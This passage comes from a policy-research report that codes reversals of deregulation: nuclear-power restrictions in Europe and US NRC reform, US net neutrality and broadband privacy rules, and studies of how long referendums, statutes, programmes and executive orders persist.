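Belgium's reversal has gone furthest. In 2003, a coalition that included Green parties passed a law requiring all seven reactors to close and banning new ones. The law did not follow an accident. Parliament repealed it by a large majority in May 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The government now wants to buy the whole fleet, including the closed reactors, from the French company Engie so that it can extend the life of the existing plants and develop new ones. The two sides still disagree about the price and have given themselves until 12 December 2026 to reach a deal. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens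 to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has drafted laws for a compulsory purchase in case the talks fail.

Italy's Senate gave final approval to a new nuclear law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write decrees on construction, waste and dismantling, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), but does not itself permit anyone to build a reactor. The government hopes for small modular reactors, which would be made largely in factories, as standard parts. Opponents ended the last attempt with a referendum and could seek another.

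Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, six years after Fukushima, but let existing ones keep running. In June 2026 parliament backed a government proposal to lift the ban, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports. Left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). They needed 50,000. The country will vote on 28 February 2027, and the ban stands until then. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* lists the right-wing People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and business representatives among those who support lifting the ban.

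Only Belgium's repeal is a completed deregulatory turn, and it is too recent to show whether it will be reversed. Italy and Switzerland will also have completed one if the Italian decrees take effect and Swiss voters agree. Any count of recoveries depends on when it is made, because restrictions can last many years before lawmakers reconsider them. Sweden's phase-out policy stood for 30 years before parliament abandoned it, and Italy's 2011 rejection of nuclear power stood for 15 years before parliament voted to reopen the question. Sweden's restrictions would have looked permanent in 2005, and some restrictions that count as strict recoveries today may also be gone by 2040.

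In all these countries, the fear that had led to the restrictions weakened while other worries grew. Italy's government cites rising demand for electricity, climate targets and the risk of relying on imported energy, a risk that became obvious when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. After the invasion, Belgium began negotiating to keep its two newest reactors open. A foreign crisis can therefore lead a government to loosen restrictions on nuclear power as well as tighten them.

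### Safety regulation in the United States

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Critics thought the first job compromised the second. In 1974 Congress split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and promotion eventually passed to the Department of Energy. No reactor disaster had prompted the change, and the separation has lasted for more than 50 years.

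The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It then required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Like the 1974 split, these rules don't count as a recovery, because they didn't restore restrictions that the government had recently removed.

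The current easing began with a law that both parties supported. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the NRC to speed up licensing, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and added to the agency's mission the principle that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went much further. It called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months.

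Fixed caps on hourly fees are meant to enforce the deadlines. The NRC charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on a review. If, for example, the cap covers 20,000 hours and a difficult design needs 25,000, the agency has to pay for the last 5,000 itself, which gives it a reason to stop asking questions. Under the order, the agency must also cut staff, according to the State of Oklahoma's public summary, *Executive Order 14300*. Tighter deadlines and fewer reviewers could make reviews more efficient or more superficial, and it is too early to tell which.

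The NRC has so far carried out only part of this. According to the White House fact sheet reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the rewriting was supposed to take 18 months, which would have meant finishing in November 2026. But the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a September interview that it would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

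| Change | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Use of military and Energy Department test data | Final rule, 22 October | Lets applicants rely on earlier tests of the same design |
| Contested hearings | Final rule, 30 October | Aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months |
| Licensing overhaul | Proposed by early July | Combines many changes in a 553-page rule |
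| Rules for existing and new plants | Proposed in September | Removes requirements that the NRC considers outdated |
| Radiation protection | Proposed | Changes a rule that protects people from radiation |

Both final rules mostly change procedure. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule on test data as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements, and the rule requires them to account for any differences between their reactor and the one the government tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will now start while staff are still reviewing an application. Opponents will have less time to prepare, but the standards for a licence stay the same.

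The larger changes are still proposals. Patel (2026) suggests in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the 553-page rule may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the September proposal would apply to plants already running as well as to new applicants. The American easing is therefore a censored case, meaning that it is too early to observe whether it will be reversed, and most of it has not yet been adopted.

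Some critics think the order has already weakened what Congress created in 1974. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the order compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House. Nieh rejects this and says the commission still makes its own decisions. If the critics are right, the separation between promoting nuclear power and regulating it could erode without Congress repealing the 1974 law.

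The ADVANCE Act will probably last longer than the order or the rules made under it, because neither party has campaigned against it.

### What a new law cannot bring back

Two of Belgium's reactors closed for good after parliament had repealed the law that required them to close. Tihange 1 stopped on 30 September 2025 and Doel 2 about two months later. Keeping a reactor open takes years of preparation. For the two reactors that got an extension, negotiations began in 2022, the owner submitted safety studies in December 2024, and each unit then spent about three months offline for an overhaul. When parliament repealed the law in May 2025, it was too late to do the same for Tihange 1 and Doel 2.

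Closure becomes harder to undo as dismantling proceeds. The second reactor at Philippsburg, in south-west Germany, shut down on the last day of 2019, and demolition of conventional buildings began the next month. Workers have since removed the fuel and begun taking apart the pipes that carried cooling water through the reactor. Even if the German parliament repealed the phase-out now, the country would have no nuclear plant it could run.

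It does not always happen so fast. Japan stopped all its reactors after Fukushima but left many of them intact, and has since restarted more than a dozen. In 2025 the NRC allowed Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022, to return to operating status. In both countries the owners still had equipment that worked or that they could repair. Whether owners can restart a plant depends on how much of it they have dismantled by the time the policy changes.

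Skills disappear more gradually, as welders, engineers and inspectors retire or find other work when nobody is building reactors. The two reactors completed at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were among the few that American companies had started in decades. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Lost experience explains only part of the delay and extra cost, because an unfinished design and the main contractor's bankruptcy also contributed.

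In Sweden, permission to build reactors has not yet led to construction. In the decade after the ban ended, no company built a reactor and four of the existing ten closed, mainly because low electricity prices had made them unprofitable. The state has agreed to take 60 per cent of Videberg Kraft, a company that plans three small reactors near the existing Ringhals plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The project still needs approval from the European Commission, which the government thinks could come in late 2027, 17 years after parliament lifted the ban. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) reports that the main construction work cannot begin until the Commission approves the project.

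Loosening can be hard to undo for similar reasons. Once a company has built a reactor under lenient rules, a government that wants it closed may have to compensate the company. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for losses caused by its phase-out. In June 2026 a Swedish inquiry proposed a new form of compensation for nuclear power that closes because of political decisions (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026). If the proposal becomes law, a future parliament could still restore the restrictions, but doing so would cost the state more.

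### Coding the three turns

| Turn | Main layer | What brought restrictions back | Time to recovery | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2010 | Statute | Fukushima, with state elections two weeks later | About eight months | Strict recovery |
| Italy, 2009 | Statute | A referendum three months after Fukushima | Almost two years | Strict recovery, until the new decrees take effect |
| Sweden, 2010 | Statute | Nothing, despite Fukushima and a change of government | None after 16 years | Persistence |

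Italy's classification is the least certain. The 2026 law leaves the old position in place until the government's decrees take effect, when the case will become a loose recovery. Anyone who thinks parliament's vote has already ended the restriction would classify it as loose now.

The German and Italian recoveries should also carry less weight than two separate events, because the same accident contributed to both.

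## Why were US internet rules restored and then lost again?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, restored US internet rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and tried to restore them again in 2024. No disaster prompted the FCC to restore the rules, unlike in Germany, where Fukushima led the government to bring back limits on nuclear power. In January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the FCC had no power to restore them.

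Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic equally. Under net neutrality rules, a provider may not block or slow particular websites and apps, or charge them for faster delivery.

Providers can profit from breaking this principle because their customers reach the internet only through them. One provider paid a fine in 2005 after blocking services that competed with its own. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalled the incident in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), its ruling on California's net neutrality law. Critics say the rules raise costs and discourage companies from investing in better networks.

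### Two legal categories

Congress has never passed a law on net neutrality, so the FCC's power to require it depends on the distinction between telecommunications services and information services in the Communications Act of 1934, as amended in 1996. A telecommunications service carries people's information unchanged, as a telephone line does. Its providers are common carriers, which must serve customers on fair and equal terms, and the FCC can regulate them closely. An information service lets people store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has much less power over it.

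Internet access arguably fits both descriptions. A provider carries data between customers and websites, but it also looks up web addresses and stores copies of popular pages so they load faster.

In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's view that cable internet was an information service. Under Chevron deference, the justices had to decide only whether the FCC's reading of the law was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. They added that the FCC could change its reading if it gave good reasons. *No More Deference* (2025), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the FCC's later reversals to these two principles.

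### From the 2010 rules to the 2025 ruling

| Step | Who acted | Legal ground | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of 2010 | FCC, under Obama | The FCC's limited power over information services | A little over two years, from November 2011 |
| Ruling of January 2014 | D.C. Circuit | The FCC cannot impose common-carrier duties on information services | 17 months without the main rules |
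| Order of 2015 | FCC, under Obama | Internet access is a telecommunications service | Three years, from June 2015 |
| Repeal of 2017 | FCC, under Trump | Internet access is an information service | In effect since June 2018 |
| Order of 2024 | FCC, under Biden | Internet access is a telecommunications service | Never took effect |
| Ruling of January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Internet access is an information service on the best reading of the law | Still stands |

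The FCC could fix the legal problem behind its 2014 defeat itself. The D.C. Circuit had objected that the agency was treating internet providers as common carriers without classifying them that way, so the FCC reclassified them in 2015. The new rules were stricter and had a firmer legal basis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2016.

Trump's appointees took over the FCC in 2017. They argued that the rules' costs outweighed their benefits, moved internet access back to the lighter category, and kept only a duty to disclose practices such as blocking and slowing. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld this order too. Within about three years, the same court had accepted opposite readings of the same words, because both were reasonable under Chevron. Two of the three judges doubted that the reasoning in *Brand X*, decided in 2005, still suited the way people used the internet, but they considered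 themselves bound by it.

Supporters of the rules also tried to restore them through Congress. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to void the repeal, but the House did not take up the resolution. In April 2019, after Democrats had won control of the House, it voted 232 to 190 to restore the 2015 rules, but the Senate did not consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate*.

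Joe Biden asked the FCC in July 2021 to restore the rules, but it could not because its members were split evenly between the parties. According to the law firm Brownstein, one of Biden's nominees for the vacant seat withdrew after a long fight in the Senate, and Democrats had no majority until the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez in September 2023. The FCC adopted its new order in April 2024, more than three years after Biden took office.

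Without that delay, the rules would probably have been restored temporarily. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright*. On 12 July the Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules, ten days before most of them were due to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). The order never took effect, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. If the Senate had confirmed a fifth member in 2021, the rules could have been in force for a year or two, and a court might have upheld them under Chevron. Trump's appointees would probably still have tried to repeal them in 2025.

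### How the end of deference may have stopped the alternation

Because of *Loper Bright*, the three Sixth Circuit judges in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) could choose between the two categories without deferring to the FCC, which no court had done before. They wrote that this would let them "end the FCC's vacillations".

The FCC had argued that a modern provider essentially just carries other companies' content. The judges relied on the legal definition of an information service, which is the offering of a "capability" for acquiring and retrieving information, among other things. They reasoned that a provider offers that capability when it connects a customer to a video or shopping site, even if it does not produce the content. They also held that *Brand X* did not bind them, because it had concerned a different FCC order.

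The FCC's past practice supported the judges in one respect. Chief Judge Sutton, who had joined an earlier ruling in the case, pointed out that the FCC had treated internet access as an information service for all but three of the previous 28 years. But the technology has changed. Judge Millett observed in 2019 that customers had once relied on their provider mainly for information services such as looking up web addresses, and that these services now matter much less. This change supports the FCC's description of a provider as a pipe.

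The end of deference does not always favour deregulation. If the Sixth Circuit had decided that internet access was a telecommunications service, a later Republican FCC could not have repealed the rules by changing the classification back. But the judges chose the reading that leaves the FCC with little power.

A future FCC could adopt the rules again and hope for a different court. The Sixth Circuit, one of several regional appeals courts, heard the case only because a judicial panel assigned it there after companies had sued in different parts of the country. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, which helped defend the rules, said the decision conflicts with rulings in two other circuits. He said he expects to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case.

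The groups could have appealed in 2025 but let the deadline pass on 8 August. Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025) reports that one apparent reason was to avoid a precedent that could prevent future FCC rules. A Supreme Court defeat would have bound every court in the country. In *The (Likely) End of the FCC's Long-Running Net Neutrality Saga*, May expects the Sixth Circuit's ruling to end the dispute, and he could be right even though the Supreme Court has not ruled. Until 2024, a Democratic majority at the FCC was enough to restore the rules. Now supporters also need another court to disagree with the Sixth Circuit and the Supreme Court to side with that court, or they need Congress to pass a new law.

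### Broadband privacy and the Congressional Review Act

The 2015 order also gave the FCC power over what providers did with their customers' data. In October 2016 the FCC used that power to require providers to get permission before they used or shared sensitive information, such as browsing history, and to report data breaches. Congress voided these privacy rules before most of them had taken effect. The Senate voted 50 to 48 and the House 215 to 205, and Trump signed the resolution on 3 April 2017.

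Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which it also used in 2021 to void the repeal of the methane limits. Hart-Curran (2026) reports in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* that Congress used the law once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017.

After such a veto, the agency may not reissue the rule "in substantially the same form", or adopt a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law that specifically allows it. This makes the repeal much harder to undo than an agency's repeal of its own rule, which the next president's appointees can adopt again. Passing such a law usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The act exempts veto resolutions from that obstacle, so fifty senators were enough to remove the privacy rules.

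The act does not define "substantially the same". In December 2023 the FCC brought back requirements to report data breaches, this time for telecommunications carriers such as telephone companies, and the industry sued. A divided Sixth Circuit panel upheld the new rule in August 2025. Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge* (2025) explains that the judges confirmed that courts may check whether an agency has obeyed the ban. They compared the new rule with the whole 2016 order and found that the rule resembled only one part of the order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

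If Congress voids a four-part order, the panel's reasoning would let an agency later adopt one of the parts, because one part is not substantially the same as four. It is less clear whether the agency could then adopt the other three one at a time, which would make the ban almost meaningless. TechFreedom, which opposed the new rule, argues in its *Amicus Brief Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC En Banc* (2025) that the FCC had reissued what Congress rejected. About two dozen Republican lawmakers and 22 Republican state attorneys general also wanted the court to reconsider, as Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Lawmakers, Attorneys General Want More Expansive Congressional Review Act* (2025) reports.

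Even if the panel's reading prevails, it does little for broadband customers, because the breach rule covers telecommunications carriers and, under the January 2025 net neutrality ruling, companies are not carriers when they sell internet access. The privacy group EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) calls that ruling a significant blow to privacy, because the 2024 order would probably have stopped providers from selling location data without consent. To restore the 2016 privacy rules, the FCC would now have to overcome both the ban on reissuing them and its lack of authority over providers.

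### What survived in the states

After the 2017 repeal, several states adopted their own net neutrality rules. California's 2018 law essentially copied the repealed federal rules for customers in the state. The FCC had tried to prevent this by declaring in its repeal order that federal policy preempted any state rule reimposing the repealed requirements.

In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down that declaration. An agency can preempt state law only where it has power to regulate, and the FCC had given up most of its power over internet access when it reclassified the service so that it could repeal the federal rules.

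Industry groups then sued California, arguing that its law conflicted with a federal policy of having no such rules. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. The judges held that a federal policy of leaving an industry unregulated cannot override state law unless federal regulators have authority over the subject. They also rejected the argument that only federal law can govern interstate communications. The decision also binds federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

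The Sixth Circuit's ruling strengthened the states' position because it confirmed that the FCC has little authority over internet access. Congress could still preempt the state laws.

California's law seems to have changed what companies do. *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026) reports that AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits as soon as the state could enforce the law, in 2021. AT&T ended the practice nationwide. Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supports the law, thinks such rules work mostly through the threat of enforcement. If so, the absence of widespread blocking since 2018 does not show whether the federal rules were necessary, because large providers still had a state law to worry about.

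In the summer of 2018, Verizon slowed the mobile connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during what was then California's largest wildfire, and told them to buy a more expensive plan. California responded the next year by banning mobile companies from slowing emergency workers' connections during emergencies. Also in 2019, Maine passed a law requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling their browsing data. Most states have no law like Maine's or like California's net neutrality law.

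Federal officials are now using grants to limit the state laws they could not preempt. In 2021 Congress created a programme of about $42 billion to extend fast internet access. In November 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which distributes the money, made it a condition of the grants that states not enforce net neutrality or broadband price rules against the companies that receive the money. The agency argues that such rules threaten the companies' finances and the construction of networks.

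The condition covers everything those companies sell in the state, not just the connections the grant pays for. Van Schewick calculates that the condition would last 14 years in California and that about 69 per cent of the state's $1.42 billion would go to five large providers, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon. California's rules would remain law, but the state could no longer enforce them against most of the market.

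*California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California became the last state to accept money from the programme, while disputing the condition. Its utilities commission wrote that accepting the grant did not free it from its duties under state law. NTIA replied that the letter did not change the terms, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). The commission says it will not sign contracts with the providers until the two sides settle their disagreements. If the condition holds, it will be a deregulatory turn in how the rules are enforced. The administration's December 2025 order on AI also uses federal funds as leverage against state laws.

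### The light-touch choice of 1996–97

Net neutrality rules apply only to the companies that connect people to the internet. The United States chose early on to regulate websites and online services lightly, and that choice has lasted much longer than any FCC order on net neutrality.

In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (Rinehart, 2024) reproduces the framework's five principles. Under these principles, the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where governments had to act, they should keep the law simple and predictable. They should recognise that older rules for telephones and broadcasting might not fit the internet,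 and treat online commerce as a global market.

Rinehart, who admires the framework, thinks the consensus behind it is gone and that no leader would propose anything similar now. American law has changed much less than the public mood he describes. Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998, withdrew part of Section 230's protection in 2018 for sites that facilitate sex trafficking, and in 2025 required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. But by the end of 2025, years of public anger at technology companies had produced many bills and few federal statutes. Congress had passed no general privacy law, and Section 230 was otherwise largely intact.

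The European Union put net neutrality into a regulation in 2015, which stayed in force while the American rules were repealed, restored and lost again. The EU also tightened other internet rules. It adopted common data protection rules in 1995 and replaced them with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. In 2022 it added laws on how large platforms handle illegal content and treat their competitors. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying some of these rules, partly by narrowing the definition of personal data.

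The count excludes the American choice of 1996–97 because it was mainly a decision not to regulate a new industry. Section 230 is a partial exception, since Congress passed it partly to override a 1995 New York court decision that treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages. But that decision was a single trial court's ruling, not an established restriction.

Leaving the case out matters because a count of reversals includes only fields where a government had already imposed rules. It does not measure how often governments eventually regulate something they first decided to leave alone. The American internet is a prominent example of a field that the federal government still mostly has not regulated.

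### Coding the three turns

| Turn | Main layer | What brought restrictions back | Time to recovery | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2014 | Agency rule, voided by a court | The FCC, on a new legal basis | 17 months | Loose recovery |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Agency rule | Nothing at federal level, though some states passed their own laws | None after eight and a half years | Persistence |
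| Broadband privacy, 2017 | Statute, voiding an agency rule | Nothing for broadband at federal level | None after more than nine and a half years | Persistence |

After a court struck down the rules in 2014, the FCC adopted stronger ones in 2015. This counts as a recovery only in a loose sense, because the new rules lasted only three years. It is also weak evidence about what follows a deliberate repeal, because the government had not wanted the rules removed and the officials who supported them still ran the FCC.

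The 2024 order does not count as a return of the net neutrality rules repealed in 2017, because it never took effect. By the same standard, a repeal that a court suspended before its starting date would not count as deregulation. Anyone who counts state laws could code the case as a loose recovery from 2021, when California's law became enforceable, but most Americans live in states without such a law.

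The privacy case is the most doubtful example of deregulation of the three, because only a few provisions of the 2016 order were in force when Congress voided it. A stricter definition would exclude the case.

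## How long do laws, executive orders and ballot decisions last?

Thirteen rollbacks of environmental, banking, nuclear and internet rules are too few to show how long policies usually last. They are also well known, and people tend to remember policies that caused repeated fights. Political scientists and economists have collected many more laws, orders and referendums, most of them obscure. These collections show how the chance of a reversal changes as a policy ages, but not how often rules are restored after deregulation, because they mix restrictions with taxes, spending and routine administration.

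### Ballot measures that barely passed or barely failed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) studied how much it matters, decades later, whether a policy passed. He traced the history of more than 800 policies on which American states had held referendums since 1900, all decided by less than about 2.5 percentage points. He used close votes because popular policies are both more likely to pass and more likely to survive, so comparing everything that passed with everything that failed would be misleading.

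The method is called regression discontinuity. Suppose 50.3 per cent of voters in one state approve a cap on loan interest, and 49.8 per cent do in another. Bad weather in one city could account for the difference, so voters in the two states probably wanted the cap about equally, but only one state gets it. Across hundreds of such votes, the other differences between states should roughly cancel out. Researchers fit one line through the outcomes of measures that failed and another through the outcomes of those that passed. The gap between the lines at the passing threshold is the estimated effect of passing.

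Freitas-Groff found that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed became law in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but few did after that.

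He scored each policy's importance on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its cost. Neither predicted how persistent the policy was, so the policies that lasted were not just the trivial ones.

He thinks the main cause is falling salience. Campaigners get a measure onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, leaving few people to revive a policy that lost or repeal one that won. As this explanation predicts, policies were less persistent if they had received more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people. He found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support. The evidence for the salience explanation is still indirect, and the differences it explains are modest.

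His estimate applies most directly to close votes. In a simulation, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after a century for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because more of those would have passed eventually anyway. In a smaller sample of bills in Congress, he found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. Taxes showed a similar pattern. Legislators can bargain over a tax rate or an emissions limit more easily than over a yes-or-no question, so a defeated regulation may be more likely to pass later in a weaker form than the referendum figures suggest.

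### Towns that vote again

Defeat looks less final in local votes on buying and protecting open land. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied regression discontinuity to 1,640 such referendums held by 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, municipalities where a measure narrowly failed held about 47 more referendums per 100 municipalities than those where one narrowly passed, and approved about 28 more.

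Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the losing towns try again and more than a quarter later succeed. But their method measures only the difference between towns that lost and towns that won. They acknowledge that part of this difference could arise because winning towns had less reason to ask voters for more money. They also can't tell whether a second vote concerned the same piece of land.

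When towns rejected a conservation measure by less than ten points and voted again, the margin improved by an average of 10.7 points. Voters may have come to favor the idea, or the first result may have been unusually poor. But on average, towns that rejected the first measure never caught up with those that passed it in the money they approved for conservation.

These results are compatible with Freitas-Groff's finding that most comebacks happen early. Land campaigns are unusually easy to repeat, because supporters can ask for a different sum or wait for a presidential election, when turnout is higher. And once a town has borrowed the money and bought the land, opponents have little left to repeal. The study is therefore good evidence that a narrow defeat often leads to a second chance, but it does not show how long a regulation lasts.

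### Landmark laws

Congress publishes no list of the laws it repeals. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 by searching old newspapers, reference books and histories.

They used survival analysis. It estimates the risk that Congress repeals a law in a given year if it has not done so yet, which is the same idea as the recovery hazard:

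risk in year t = laws repealed in year t ÷ laws still in force at the start of year t

If 200 laws are still in force after five years and Congress repeals four of them in the following year, the risk of repeal for that year is 2 per cent. A law still in force when the data end is a censored case, and it counts among the laws at risk in every year up to that point.

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that a law is most likely to be repealed within ten years of its passage, and that the probability then drops sharply. It attributes the drop largely to policy feedback, in which the companies and citizens who benefit from a law organise to defend it.

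His own best-known examples are much older laws. After the Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, they repealed the national speed limit after 21 years, the main federal welfare programme after 61, and the core of the Glass-Steagall Act after 66. Each old law is fairly safe in any single year, but there are so many of them that some are still repealed. If 50 young laws each face a 2 per cent risk in a given year and 1,000 old ones each face a 0.2 per cent risk, Congress will repeal about one young law and two old ones that year.

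The Republicans of 1995 also fit the conditions that Ragusa and Birkhead consider most important. Repeals were most likely when a party had just returned to power after a long absence and its members agreed with one another. For a party newly back in power, a one-standard-deviation rise in unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 per cent, but greater unity made no difference when a party had already controlled both chambers for a decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were also especially likely to be repealed.

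Repeal is difficult even for a determined majority. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than amendments, renewals, spending bills or new laws. Ragusa argues that the sponsors of a new law can add or change provisions to win votes, while the sponsors of a repeal can only offer a return to the previous position. He also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. This weakens the argument that governments mostly reverse policies that fail, although he studied repeals of all kinds of laws, not reversals of deregulation.

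Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, used Ragusa and Birkhead's newspaper counts to help identify three major domestic repeal campaigns since 1900. The campaign against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, succeeded in 1933, 14 years after the states ratified it. The campaign against part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 law that limits the power of trade unions, has never succeeded, although the Democrats called for the Act's full or partial repeal in nine election platforms between 1948 and 1980. The Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, failed in 2017. One in three is a poor estimate of how often repeal campaigns succeed, because a long, unsuccessful campaign generates more headlines than a quick repeal.

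Counts of repeals also leave out laws that Congress weakens by other means. In 2017 the Republicans left the Affordable Care Act in place but cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Before the 2025–26 Congress began work, Ragusa predicted that two of Joe Biden's laws, which subsidised clean energy and computer chips, had a good chance of surviving. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories, but it ended the tax credit for electric cars and cut short much of the support for wind and solar power. Because Congress repealed neither law as a whole, a dataset of formal repeals would record both as intact.

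### Programmes and agencies

Federal programmes are less durable than the laws that create them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks every domestic programme that the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, and finds that Congress commonly ends or restructures them, contrary to the popular belief that they last for ever. Congress was most likely to do so when its party balance differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme.

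An agency's risk of closure first rises and then falls as it ages. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. They argue that politicians need time to learn how a new agency performs before they decide to close it, so the risk peaks some time after its creation. Agencies were also safer when the budget deficit was high, which makes sense because closing an agency costs money at first.

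If the same applies to a deregulatory law, its risk of reversal may not be highest in the first year either. Opponents need evidence of harm, and often an election, before they can act.

### Executive orders

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, so orders ought to be short-lived. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results suggest that presidents are more likely to revoke orders signed by predecessors they disagree with.

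But most orders are never revoked. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended her data to nearly 6,500 orders, up to January 2021, and found that presidents had formally revoked only about a quarter of them. During the next full presidential term, 11 per cent were revoked. Having a successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation in that term by about 4.5 percentage points.

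Even those figures overstate political conflict. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the revoked orders as obsolete or inactive.

*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change existing orders, counts amendments as well. Of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, presidents revoked 31 per cent and amended 21 per cent. They were less likely to change an order when they were unpopular or faced a hostile Congress, although they needed nobody's formal consent. The manuscript also reports that, in their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Each predecessor had issued roughly 275 to 365 orders, so each new president revoked between 3 and 7 per cent of them.

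These averages may be a poor guide to the orders that matter most to the parties. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI safety. Lowande and Poznansky also describe the "Mexico City" policy, which bars American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it, every Democratic president since has dropped it, and every Republican president since Clinton has brought it back, most recently in 2025. Presidents have made these changes by memorandum, so counts of executive orders don't include them.

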